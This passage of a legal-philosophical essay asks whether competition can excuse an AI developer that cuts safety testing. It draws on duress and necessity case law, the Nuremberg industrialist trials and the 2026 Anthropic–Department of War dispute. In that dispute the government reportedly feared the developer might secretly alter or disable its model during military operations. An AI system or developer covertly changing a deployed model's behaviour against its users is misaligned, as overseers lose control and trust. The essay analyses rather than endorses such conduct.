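The case for duress is hardly stronger if the rival brings its release forward on purpose to hurt Developer A, because judges expect competitors to do this. New Zealand's Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2020 in *Dold v Murphy*, which Lord Burrows discussed. Murphy owned 6.2 per cent of a tourism company and blocked its 112 million Australian dollar sale until his two partners had each agreed to pay him an extra two million. The court rejected the duress claim and said that he was entitled to act in his own interest, "even if his actions were both unexpected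 and ungenerous."

Causation is easier to show. English judges ask whether the pressure was a significant cause of the agreement, and Developer A's managers cut the tests because they feared losing revenue and funding. But they made that decision within their own company, so there is no agreement for a court to set aside.

Developer A has a weaker case than Times Travel did on the remaining element. Times Travel was weeks from closing, whereas Developer A expected to lose a fifth of its revenue and a funding round, and may have had other ways of getting through eight weeks.

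The plea of duress looks stronger if a particular person applies the pressure, like the investor who threatens to withdraw unless Developer A signs over shares. Suppose this investor also demands an immediate release, and would breach a signed contract by withdrawing. The threat would then be unlawful, and Developer A might well be able to recover its shares.

Even then, the developer would have a claim only against the investor. It would have no defense against the people its model harmed, though they might reasonably blame the investor as well. When the only pressure comes from competition, there is no threatener to share the blame.

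### A real threat: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic did receive an explicit threat, from the US government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, and the company believed that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

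Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

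Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, saying it "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic feared the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

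The government had its own reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He objected that the company wanted to restrict the department beyond what the law required, had claimed a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military decisions. A Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, argued that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer (2026),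 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

Thayer's argument is a reasonable case for choosing another supplier but a weaker defence of everything Hegseth did. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The government had given the company a security clearance while the restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft, saying the two sides were "very close here".

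The courts have reached conflicting results, partly because Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own procedure for court challenges. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and exceeded its powers under a statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". She added that the department was free to choose any AI supplier.

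Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend it. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority read the statute as requiring no bad motive, so the risk could lie in "what Anthropic does, not why", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to deal with deliberate subversion by deceptive means.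 She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor could become a risk simply by being able and willing to enforce restrictions the department found unreasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. At that point one designation stood and a judge had struck down the other.

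This pressure resembles duress much more than competition does. Hegseth made a specific demand with a deadline, and he intended the threat to secure Anthropic's agreement. By Nozick's measure, refusing to buy Claude would have been ordinary bargaining, but barring unrelated military contractors from dealing with Anthropic would leave the company much worse off than it could normally expect. The two measures Hegseth threatened also point to bad faith. As Judge Lin observed, using the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. If her view of the law is right, the threat was unlawful and the pressure was very probably illegitimate. If the appeals court is right about the statute before it, part of the threat was lawful, and an English court would have to decide the harder questions on which Lord Hodge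 and Lord Burrows disagreed.

The resemblance is incomplete in one respect, because a true threat lets the victim avoid the harm by giving in. In a later court filing, the government said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. She treated the measures mainly as punishment for the company's public criticism. That required her to ask whether they would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking out, and the government did not dispute that they would. The wording is similar to that of the duress test, but this test limits what officials may do to their critics and doesn't excuse anyone who gives in.

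Anthropic did not give in, so it has no agreement to undo. If it had signed, and the military had then used Claude in a weapon that killed the wrong people, Anthropic might have been able to cancel the contract, but the victims' families could still have asked why it supplied a system it believed was unfit for the purpose. Anthropic could at least have named the official who threatened it, although under English criminal law a threat of financial loss would not have been enough for a defence of duress.

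On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its pause commitment. The policy gave competition, not the Pentagon, as a main reason for the change. Within three days, Anthropic had withdrawn that promise under pressure from competitors who had threatened nothing, and had kept two separate restrictions despite an explicit threat from the government. Competition can therefore affect a developer at least as strongly as a threat does, whether or not it can amount to duress.

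## The view that circumstances can coerce without a threatening party

Developer A's plea fails in contract law because nobody demanded anything of it. It might once have failed in English criminal law for a similar reason, since it was unclear whether people had any defence when events pressed them into a crime. In 1977 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against a general defence of this kind, but judges began to create one in 1986.

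### Willer, Conway, Martin and Pommell

Mark Willer was driving up a narrow road when he met a gang of 20 to 30 youths. One threatened to kill him, and another threatened to kill his passenger. When Willer tried to turn round, they surrounded the car, banged on it and attacked a passenger in the back seat. He escaped by driving onto the pavement and through a gap in front of some shops at about ten miles an hour. Prosecutors charged him with reckless driving. The trial judge ruled out a defence of necessity, so Willer changed his plea to guilty. According to *Regina v Willer (Mark Edward)*, he received ten penalty points and an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

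In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered duress in Willer's case. This stretched the defence, which ordinarily applies when somebody threatens a person to make them commit the offence. Willer chose to escape by driving on the pavement, and none of the youths had told him to.

The Court of Appeal explained the step two years later in *Regina v Francis Gerald Conway* (1988). Conway was in a parked car with a passenger, Tonna, who had narrowly escaped a shooting a few weeks earlier that severely injured another man. By Conway's account, two men in ordinary clothes ran towards the car, Tonna screamed at him to drive off, and he fled in panic, ignoring a "No Entry" sign. The men were police officers who wanted to arrest Tonna. They said that one of them had shown Conway his warrant card and that Conway had forced other cars off the road. A jury convicted Conway of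 reckless driving. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had not had the chance to consider his fear, though it thought a properly directed jury would probably still have convicted him.

Lord Justice Woolf called the defence "duress of circumstances" and said that it was subject to the same limits as duress by threats. He relied on an earlier case in which Lord Hailsham had said that duress arises from another person's wrongful threats and necessity from any other objective danger, but that this was "a distinction without a relevant difference". Lord Hailsham could not see how a person of ordinary fortitude could be excused for giving in to one kind of pressure and not the other. In *Conway* the danger did not exist, but it was enough that Conway might reasonably have believed it did.

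The judges also had to address a 1987 case in which a driver called Denton had told the court that he took no risks and drove carefully throughout. He could not plead necessity, because by his own account he had needed at most to drive, not to drive recklessly. Conway could plead it because he admitted that fear had made him drive faster and less carefully than usual. Developer A likewise cannot claim both that its shortened tests were adequate and that competition forced it to release an unsafe model.

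In *Regina v Martin (Colin)*, decided in November 1988, Colin Martin had driven his son to work while banned from driving. The son had overslept and risked losing his job. Martin said that his wife, who had suicidal tendencies, had threatened to kill herself unless he drove. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quayle & Ors v R* (2005), the judges held that a jury should have heard this defence, however sceptically one might view it. Mr Justice Simon Brown said it did not matter whether the risk of death was "by murder or by suicide or, indeed, by accident". He gave the example of a banned driver whose wife has a heart attack in remote countryside and who has to get her to hospital at once, though nobody has made a threat.

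*Regina v Pommell* (1995) extended the defence beyond driving. Police found Pommell in bed with a loaded shotgun. He said that during the night he had persuaded a man who meant to shoot the people who had killed a friend to hand it over, and that his brother was going to take it to the police in the morning. The Court of Appeal held that a jury should have considered the defence, and accepted that it applied to all crimes except murder, attempted murder and some forms of treason. Lord Justice Kennedy thought it unsatisfactory to rely on prosecutors to drop such cases or on courts to impose no punishment, since a truthful defendant left unpunished would still have a criminal conviction.

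Pommell's story is the English case most like the argument that a careful developer should hold dangerous technology so that a careless one does not. But in that story, Pommell took the gun from the man who was going to use it and planned to give it up within hours. When Developer A releases its model, the rival still has its own, so the public faces both.

### The conditions today

Lord Bingham listed the main limits on duress in *Hasan*, and the Court of Appeal thought that his reasons for keeping the defence narrow also applied when the pressure came from events. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, gives its lawyers a similar account in the CPS's *Defences* (2018). Taken together, these sources allow defendants to rely on duress of circumstances only if:

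- they feared death or serious injury;
- the danger threatened them, someone close to them, or someone for whose safety they could reasonably regard themselves as responsible;
- their belief in the danger was reasonable as well as genuine;
- the danger came from outside them;
- the danger directly caused the offence;
- the danger was imminent, and they could not reasonably have escaped it in another way, for example by going to the police;
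- they acted reasonably and in proportion to the danger;
- a sober person of reasonable firmness with the same relevant characteristics might have done the same;
- they had not voluntarily exposed themselves to the danger;
- the charge is not murder, attempted murder or one of the excluded kinds of treason.

Duress does not require anyone to have made a threat. The criminal lawyer Jonathan Herring illustrates this with a problem for students in *Criminal Law* (2020). A man will die unless he takes certain tablets every two hours. He runs out, and his doctor will give him more only if he injures his wife, which he does. Robert Nozick would ask whether the doctor has made a threat or an offer. Herring answers that the threat of death need not come from the doctor, since a court can treat the case as duress of circumstances. The most important question is whether the man acted reasonably, and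 he might have been able to go to the police instead.

Once defendants have produced some evidence of duress, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Lord Bingham, following J. C. Smith, saw this as one reason to keep the defence narrow, because duress often depends on claims that prosecutors can hardly investigate. People who judge Developer A outside a courtroom don't have to give it the benefit of the doubt. The company knows far more than they do about its finances and its talks with investors, so they can reasonably ask it for evidence.

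The English case closest to a commercial plea is probably *Cole* (1994), which the CPS summarises. Cole robbed several building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence. He could not plead duress by threats, because the lender had demanded repayment, not robbery. The judges also rejected duress of circumstances, because the link between the danger and the robberies was not direct or immediate enough. Developer A also chose its own way of relieving financial pressure. It could have cut other costs, borrowed money or asked its investors for more time, so it would have to show that skipping the tests was its only option.

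### Why the danger must come from outside

Two convicted murderers, Rodger and Rose, escaped from Parkhurst Prison after the Home Secretary increased their minimum terms. They said that they would have killed themselves if they had stayed, and the prosecution was prepared to concede this. In *Regina v Rodger, Rose* (1997), the Court of Appeal still held that they had no defence. In every earlier case, something "extraneous to the offender himself" had caused the crime, but here the only cause was the prisoners' own thoughts and emotions. The judges feared that a defence based on these would give sufficiently vulnerable people a licence to commit crime.

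Defence lawyers in *Quayle* pointed out that this rule produces some odd results. Martin might escape conviction for driving while banned to prevent his wife's suicide, but she would have no defence if she had broken a driving ban herself because she knew she would otherwise take her own life. The Court of Appeal kept the rule because judges and juries need facts they can check, and without them prosecutors would face defences that are almost impossible to test.

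*Quayle* concerned people who had grown, imported or carried cannabis to relieve their own or other people's pain. One was an amputee who rated his usual pain at eight out of ten. The court rejected all their defences, mainly because Parliament had already decided who could use cannabis and how. It also held that pain was too subjective to count, and that the defence required an imminent danger of physical injury. Two of the defendants had brought cannabis from Switzerland for a clinic with about 700 patients, many seriously ill. The judges accepted that these two may well have been motivated by compassion, but thought they had acted deliberately over a long period and had had every opportunity to stop.

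Most of the pressure on Developer A passes the test in *Rodger and Rose*. A rival's release date, customers' cancellations and an investor's withdrawal all happen outside the company, and outsiders can verify them. Its managers' wish to lead the field, or their fear of coming second, is closer to the prisoners' state of mind. In a real company, the outside pressure would be hard to separate from the managers' own motives, since managers who badly want to lead will tend to see a rival's announcement as an emergency.

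The imminence requirement is harder to meet. Lord Bingham said a defendant must expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately. Developer A had two weeks before its rival's release, and its losses would have come even later. Anthropic has a weaker case on this point because it dropped its pause commitment over pressure it only expected.

### Where lawyers still require a threat

By contrast, the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws, allows defendants to plead duress only if someone coerced them by using or threatening "unlawful force" against them or another person. Section 2.09 also requires that a person of reasonable firmness in their situation would have been unable to resist. People who break the law because of a storm, a fire or an illness have to rely on section 3.02, a rule of lesser evils that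 provides a justification rather than an excuse. They must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the law was meant to prevent.

The difference would hardly matter for most of the English defendants. A banned driver who takes his dying wife to hospital, for example, avoids a greater harm than he risks, so the lesser-evils rule covers him. The difference matters when the harm done is at least as great as the harm avoided. Suppose a driver on a mountain sees two people lying unconscious in the road. If a gunman in the passenger seat threatens to kill him unless he drives over them, he can plead duress, and a jury will decide whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted. If his brakes fail and he can save himself only by driving over them, he has no defence under either section, since two deaths are a greater evil than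 one.

The Institute's commentary on the Code defends this result. If a court excuses someone who gave in to a threat, prosecutors can still charge the person who made it, but if it excuses someone whom nature put under pressure, nobody will answer for the harm. Whether there is somebody to punish has nothing to do with how hard the pressure was to resist, and Lord Hailsham's argument seems stronger on that point, because the driver with failed brakes is no freer than the driver with a gun to his head.

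Still, the commentary's worry also applies to rival developers. If each could use the other's haste as an excuse, nobody would be held responsible for the injuries. Under the Code's approach, Developer A could not use competition as an excuse at all. It would have to argue, as Anthropic does, that going ahead prevented more harm than it caused.

Australian judges also still require a threat. In *The King v Anna Rowan* (2024), a woman charged over the sexual abuse of her daughters pleaded duress by her partner. The High Court of Australia held that the defence requires a demand to commit the offence, although a court can infer both threat and demand from the circumstances. The Judicial Commission of NSW, which publishes guidance for judges, reads the decision as confirming that duress of circumstances is not part of Australian common law. Necessity remains a separate defence there. Brain's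 *Rethinking the defence of duress* says the court left open whether to recognise duress of circumstances in future.

### Acts that are morally involuntary

Canadian judges have gone furthest in explaining why pressure from events can excuse a crime. In *Perka v The Queen*, the case of the smugglers who took shelter on the Canadian coast, Justice Dickson borrowed an idea from the American scholar George Fletcher, who imagined a lost climber breaking into a mountain cabin to avoid freezing to death. The climber controls his body and could stay outside, so his act is not literally involuntary. But Dickson thought the climber's choice to break the law was "no true choice at all", because normal human instincts compelled it. In Dickson's view, such an act is morally involuntary, and punishing it would be unfair.

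The Irish Law Reform Commission makes the same distinction. If a sudden storm blows a car into a pedestrian, the driver has no choice and so does not need to plead duress or necessity. People who plead these defences did have a choice, but they had to choose between breaking the law and letting themselves or someone else suffer serious harm.

Dickson set three limits. The danger must be so urgent that waiting would be unreasonable, the person must have no reasonable legal way out, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided. The jury had acquitted the smugglers, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether the smugglers had a legal alternative. A later Canadian judgment, which the legal research company Alexi quotes in *the common law defence of necessity*, applied the urgency requirement to weapons. Living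 in a high-crime neighbourhood does not by itself justify carrying an illegal weapon, because the danger there is ongoing and an emergency must be more specific.

That comparison is awkward for AI developers because they always face competition. Developer A can point to a particular release and its date, which is more specific than a bad neighbourhood. But if it had dropped its testing rule permanently because rivals are always close behind, it would be much more like the person who carries a weapon every day.

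Not everyone accepts Dickson's theory. In *A Choice Among Values*, Berger rejects moral involuntariness, and excuses generally, as a basis for necessity. He holds that people who act out of necessity are justified by the values they choose to protect. If he is right, a company that cites its circumstances as a defense has to show that its choice was a good one. Justice Wilson, writing separately in *Perka*, accepted that necessity could be a justification but limited it to people discharging a legal duty. Developer A has no legal duty to keep up with its rivals, so her view would help it even less.

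### How a market can force people

The cases described so far involve danger to life. The claim that competition itself can force people comes from political philosophy, and its best-known source is Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867). In Marx's account, a manufacturer finds a faster method of production, sells below the usual price and takes customers from the others. They must then adopt the method or lose their businesses, and once they all have, the first manufacturer loses the advantage and has to look for another. Marx called these pressures the "coercive laws of competition". They act on all owners, ruthless or kind, and he wrote in his preface that he did not hold individuals responsible for economic relations that had shaped them.

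One of his examples closely resembles the developers' plea. In 1863 twenty-six firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, wrote to the government about the long hours that children worked there. They deplored the practice but said no agreement among manufacturers could end it, and asked for a law. Parliament extended its factory legislation to the potteries the following year. The owners' request makes their claim more believable, because the law they wanted would bind them as well as their competitors.

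Marx explained why firms behave as they do, but he did not say what it means to force someone. G. A. Cohen's definition is that people are forced to do something if they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen tested Nozick's view against two villagers. Victor has a right of way across a farmer's land, and the farmer wrongly puts up a fence that Victor cannot climb. William crosses another farmer's land only because that farmer tolerates it, and the farmer puts up the same kind of fence for good reasons. Nozick's view implies that only Victor is forced to take another route. Cohen replied that William is forced just as much, and that the farmer's right to build the fence affects only whether William can complain about it.

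This is a convincing answer to Nozick. So if Developer A had no acceptable alternative, it can truthfully say that a rival's lawful release forced it to act.

In another essay, "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key, which will let out only one of them. Each is free to leave, since nobody else is trying to, but they cannot all leave. Cohen thought workers were in this position, because any one of them might start a business but most could not. The collective action problem that Anthropic describes is the reverse, since the group is free to slow down but no single member is.

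Serena Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) adds a condition about motive, that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because no alternative is acceptable. For example, Daisy wants to leave her desert city and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die in the desert, so her choice is not voluntary. Wendy could not leave her city because it has an electric fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants and no wish to go. Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard, not by how the person feels about it.

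This account raises two questions about Developer A, and the managers cannot settle either by saying how trapped they felt. The first is whether becoming a smaller company with less money was an unacceptable outcome or only an unwelcome one. The second is whether they released the model to avoid that outcome. If they had always meant to release it early, and the rival's announcement only gave them a good explanation, they acted as freely as Wendy.

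### Being forced and being excused

Even if competition forced Developer A, it does not follow that the people Developer A harmed should excuse it. Cohen held that people are free to do what they are forced to do, since otherwise they could not do it. People who are forced to do something still act, and others can ask whether they should have acted differently.

English judges have refused a defence to people whose options were far worse than a company's. In 1971 the Court of Appeal ordered squatters out of empty council houses in London. No homes were available for them, and the judges accepted that they had been living in "quite deplorable conditions". They had behaved in an orderly way and repaired the houses. On Cohen's definition they were clearly forced, but Lord Denning feared that a defence of necessity would "open the door to many excuses". Their case was also easier to sympathise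 with than Developer A's, because they had occupied unused buildings and injured nobody.

The most extreme example is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Two shipwrecked sailors, after almost three weeks in an open boat, killed and ate a seventeen-year-old cabin boy who was very ill. No one had threatened them, but they expected to starve. The court convicted them of murder, and the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. The judges recognised that the temptation had been terrible, but thought that the sailors' hunger did not weaken the boy's claim to his own life. Similarly, the pottery owners could be forced in a milder way and still owe something to the children who worked for them. Developer A's customers and investors cannot release it from what it owes to strangers.

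This reply is sound, but it doesn't defeat the plea, because courts can excuse someone who commits a crime under duress even though the victim usually has a claim to protection too. The cases of the squatters and the sailors show that a lack of acceptable alternatives is not enough for an excuse, but *Conway* and *Martin* show that pressure without a threatener can count.

Suppose Developer A had released its model early because a hospital's software had failed, patients would have died that night without a replacement, and nothing else was available in time. Few people would refuse to consider the company's explanation just because nobody had threatened it. The absence of a threatening party does not defeat its actual plea either. Under the English doctrine, that plea depends on what the company feared, how soon it expected the harm, and what else it could have done.

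## Whether losing a business is a grave enough threat

Developer A's managers feared that waiting would cost the company a fifth of its revenue and a funding round. That is a serious loss, but since the eighteenth century English judges have rejected duress based on anything less than a fear of death or serious injury, even when they thought many people would have given in.

### Why the defence stops at death and serious injury

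A Scottish tenant called M'Growther stood trial in 1746 for joining the Jacobite rebellion. He said his landlord, the Duke of Perth, had threatened to burn the houses and drive off the cattle of tenants who refused to march. The Chief Justice told the jury that fear of losing houses or goods was no excuse for joining rebels, and that only force against the person and a present fear of death could excuse it.

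Lord Simon defended the rule that threats to property do not count as duress in the House of Lords case *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). Lynch had driven gunmen to the murder of a policeman in Belfast, and said he had expected them to shoot him if he refused. Lord Simon, who dissented from the decision to allow the defence, admitted that threats to property could be just as hard to resist. He imagined a fugitive who threatens to bankrupt a man's son unless the man drives him to the airport. Many ordinary people would agree to drive. But Lord Simon said the law had to draw a line somewhere, and that it drew one "between threats to property and threats to the person".

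So the limit does not imply that financial threats are easy to resist, and Developer A's managers may have felt as trapped as they say. The defence is also open to people with mixed motives. Valderrama-Vega, who imported cocaine, said that a criminal organisation had threatened to kill him, but he was also heavily in debt and feared that somebody would reveal his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal held in 1985 that he could rely on the death threat if he would not have committed the crime without it, even if it was not his only reason. Debt and fear of exposure could not support the defence by themselves.

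Lord Judge gave a reason for excluding lesser pressures from the defence of duress in the Court of Appeal's *A v R* (2012). A woman had truthfully told the police that her husband had raped her, and then falsely said she had lied. She said she had felt immense guilt, and thought it better for the children to lose their mother for a few months than their father for years. The judges found no threat of violence behind the retraction and upheld her conviction for perverting the course of justice, although they had already replaced her prison sentence with a community order. Lord Judge said that the circumstances in which people feel under pressure are "virtually infinite". A defence that covered all of them would leave few crimes without an excuse.

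Even a threat of being locked up may not be enough to support a defence of duress. In *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), police found three people in a London cannabis factory who said that others had threatened them and padlocked them in. One of them argued on appeal that a threat of false imprisonment should support the defence without any threat of death or injury. Lord Justice Gross rejected the appeal on the facts, since she had a working phone and plenty of food, and there was a key in the living area. He added a provisional view that the defence should not cover threats of false imprisonment alone, and said that in this area he would put practical policy ahead of strict logic. A threat to a company's revenue is less serious than a threat to lock someone up, so it has no prospect of supporting the defence.

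Poverty also fails as a defence. In *Southwark v Williams*, a case about London squatters, Lord Justice Edmund Davies said that necessity could easily become "simply a mask for anarchy". He noted that the defence had succeeded only in urgent situations of imminent peril. The squatters' homelessness was a lasting condition, as is competition among AI developers.

Some of these reasons matter less outside a courtroom, but Lord Judge's point still applies. Companies almost always cut safety measures to save money or time, so if financial pressure excused the cuts, safety rules would have very little effect.

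### Industrialists at Nuremberg

The closest precedents involving business owners concern crimes far worse than anything in Developer A's case. In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the heads of several German companies that had used prisoners of war, deported civilians and concentration camp inmates as forced labour. The industrialists argued that the government had set their production quotas and supplied no other workers, and that refusing would have been dangerous.

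Friedrich Flick, who controlled a large coal and steel group, stood trial with five colleagues. According to *The Flick Trial*, the official law report of the case, the judges found that the Nazi authorities treated anything that hindered war production as sabotage, sometimes punishing it with death, and that the secret police were always ready to inflict "savage and immediate punishment". The judges therefore found a "clear and present danger" and accepted the plea of necessity for four of the six men. According to Legal Tools, a database of international criminal law, the tribunal acquitted three of these four on every charge and convicted the fourth, Steinbrinck, over his links with the SS.

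The plea failed for Flick and his colleague Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had obtained a larger quota for building railway freight cars and a large number of Russian prisoners to do the work. The judges held that the plant's management had initiated these steps to keep the plant as close to full capacity as possible, not out of fear.

Six months later, another tribunal rejected the plea of Alfried Krupp and his colleagues. Under *United States v Krupp* (1948), pressure had to overpower the will of the accused and make them do what they would not otherwise have done. The judges asked what each defendant had honestly believed, a test more generous to defendants than the English one, which requires a reasonable belief. But they found that the firm had shown an "ardent desire" to employ forced labour, so its will had coincided with the government's. Flick's employees, by contrast, had not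 wanted forced labourers. The tribunal that tried the directors of the chemical company IG Farben also relied on Flick's case, and held that necessity was not available to people who had gone beyond their orders on their own initiative (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*).

The Krupp tribunal also asked whether the danger was grave enough. According to the law report's paraphrase, the worst outcome of refusing to use slave labour would probably have been Krupp losing his plant and his colleagues losing their posts. In the official text, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, the judges went further, saying that even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of workers they exposed every day to starvation and air raids. The judges also remarked on how far the victims outnumbered the defendants.

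The ruling leaves open whether losing a plant could ever be a grave enough threat. The tribunal's main ground was that the firm had wanted the workers, and it was weighing the loss of the plant against slave labour. Cutting safety tests short is a much smaller wrong, so a smaller danger might be proportionate. But the two rules the judges quoted (also reproduced by Mazal Library) are both hard for a company to meet. The German criminal code required a present danger to life and limb. The Anglo-American rule required an evil "both serious and irreparable", and Developer A could win back its customers or find other investors.

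The judges also noticed that the defence contradicted itself. The defendants said they had obeyed out of fear of the Gestapo, but also claimed credit for defying it, for example by supporting a company doctor who did not want to carry out its order on the pregnancies of workers from eastern Europe. A developer that says it cannot resist competition, but also advertises the times it held a model back, is open to the same objection, although it can answer that the pressure was weaker then.

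Another of Krupp's arguments is closer to what AI developers say. Defence lawyers claimed that Germany's economic emergency justified taking property from occupied countries. In *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, an extract published by the Red Cross (ICRC) for teaching, the judges replied that the laws of war exist for such emergencies, and would no longer be laws if a country could ignore them whenever it thought its own situation critical. Safety frameworks are similar, because a promise to finish testing matters most when a company would prefer not to. The comparison is weaker in that the laws of war bind both sides, while Developer A's policy binds only Developer A. That makes the policy harder to keep, but Developer A knew this when it published the policy.

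### The dynamited oil rig

American law on foreign bribery also distinguishes violence from commercial pressure, in cases involving conduct much less serious than Krupp's. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids paying foreign officials to win business. Prosecutors charged Frederic Bourke, an American investor, over bribes meant to persuade officials in Azerbaijan to privatise the state oil company and let his group take part. Bourke argued that if any payments were made, the officials had extorted them.

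In *United States v. Kozeny*, Scheindlin (2008) used two examples from the legislative history of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to distinguish extortion from bribery. A company that pays an official to keep an oil rig from being dynamited is a victim of "true extortion" and lacks the corrupt intent that the crime requires. A company that pays because an official demands money for entry to a market does commit the crime. The demand may be just as improper, but the company consciously chose to pay when it could have walked away.

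This rule is more generous than the English one because an oil rig is property, though people usually work on a rig. The rule depends on whether the payer can leave. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission later took a stricter line in *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2012), which says that economic coercion alone does not amount to extortion. American courts also recognise duress as a separate defence, and Judge Scheindlin noted that it requires a threat of force and a well-founded fear of death or serious injury.

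The judge made another ruling that bears on excuses generally. Azerbaijan's criminal code relieved people of responsibility for bribes that officials had extorted from them, and Bourke argued that this made the payments lawful. She disagreed, because the rule excused the person who paid without making the payment itself lawful.

A jury convicted Bourke of conspiracy in 2009. In a later opinion in *United States v. Kozeny*, the judge cited evidence of what Bourke had known. A witness had asked Bourke why the deal's promoter, Viktor Kozeny, had diluted the investors' shares. Bourke answered that Kozeny had called it "a necessary cost of doing business" and had brought in new partners who would help the deal go through.

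Staying among the leading AI developers is mostly a matter of market entry in this sense. Nobody will destroy Developer A's offices if it finishes its tests, but it will lose some customers and influence. A company that cannot accept that loss has made a choice about what it values.

### Lost profit, lost rank and insolvency

Developer A could describe its fear in four ways, of which lost profit is the weakest plea. It fails under the English rule, both rules the Krupp tribunal quoted, and American bribery law. Every safety measure also costs money, so a company that may drop a measure to avoid losing money has not really committed to it.

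Losing rank seems more serious if being at the frontier helps a company prevent harm, as developers argue, but the company has to prove that it does. Without that proof, losing first place means losing money and prestige. Krupp's colleagues stood to lose their posts, and the tribunal did not think this came close to excusing them.

Insolvency is different in kind, because a company that closes cannot catch up later. It may also hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as cleaners, junior staff and unpaid suppliers. English law still treats insolvency as a loss of property, as Lord Simon's example of the bankrupt son shows. Developer A could not rely on the threat of insolvency anyway, because a company that expects to keep four-fifths of its revenue is not about to close unless it is already deep in debt.

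### A catastrophe caused by a less careful rival

Developer A might instead say that it feared for the public. If it waited, a rival with weaker safeguards would dominate the market, and the rival's model might help someone start an epidemic or disable a power grid. This danger is easily grave enough for duress, because many people could die.

Under English law, duress also depends on whose life is in danger, so a developer would have to claim responsibility for the public's safety. It could base this claim on understanding the risks better than most. But the public includes the people its own untested model endangers, and a company that accepts responsibility for their safety can hardly dismiss its tests as a private matter.

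A manager who releases a model to prevent a worse catastrophe claims to have chosen the lesser evil, which also changes the plea from an excuse into a justification. The CPS quotes the classic statement of necessity by the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, which requires that the act was the only way to avoid the evil, went no further than reasonably necessary, and did no disproportionate harm. Sincere fear is not enough to meet these conditions, so Developer A needs evidence that its release lowered the combined risk from its own model and its rival's.

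Franz Schlegelberger, a senior official in the Nazi justice ministry, made a similar argument at another Nuremberg trial, saying he had stayed in office because a worse man would have replaced him. Brutality did increase after he resigned, according to Famous Trials, a website about historic court cases. The judges accepted that his prediction had largely come true and that he loathed the evil he did, but they still convicted him. Although his case is far more extreme than a premature product release, it shows that correctly predicting a worse successor may not be a sufficient defense, because people are still responsible for their own actions.

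Developer A's evidence about its rival would probably be second-hand, coming from published test results, former employees or rumour. That need not defeat the plea. In *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016), a young woman carried drugs after her boyfriend told her that his life depended on it. The trial judge thought that duress required first-hand experience of the threat, but on appeal the prosecution did not defend that view and argued instead that the danger had not been immediate.

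### How soon the danger must come

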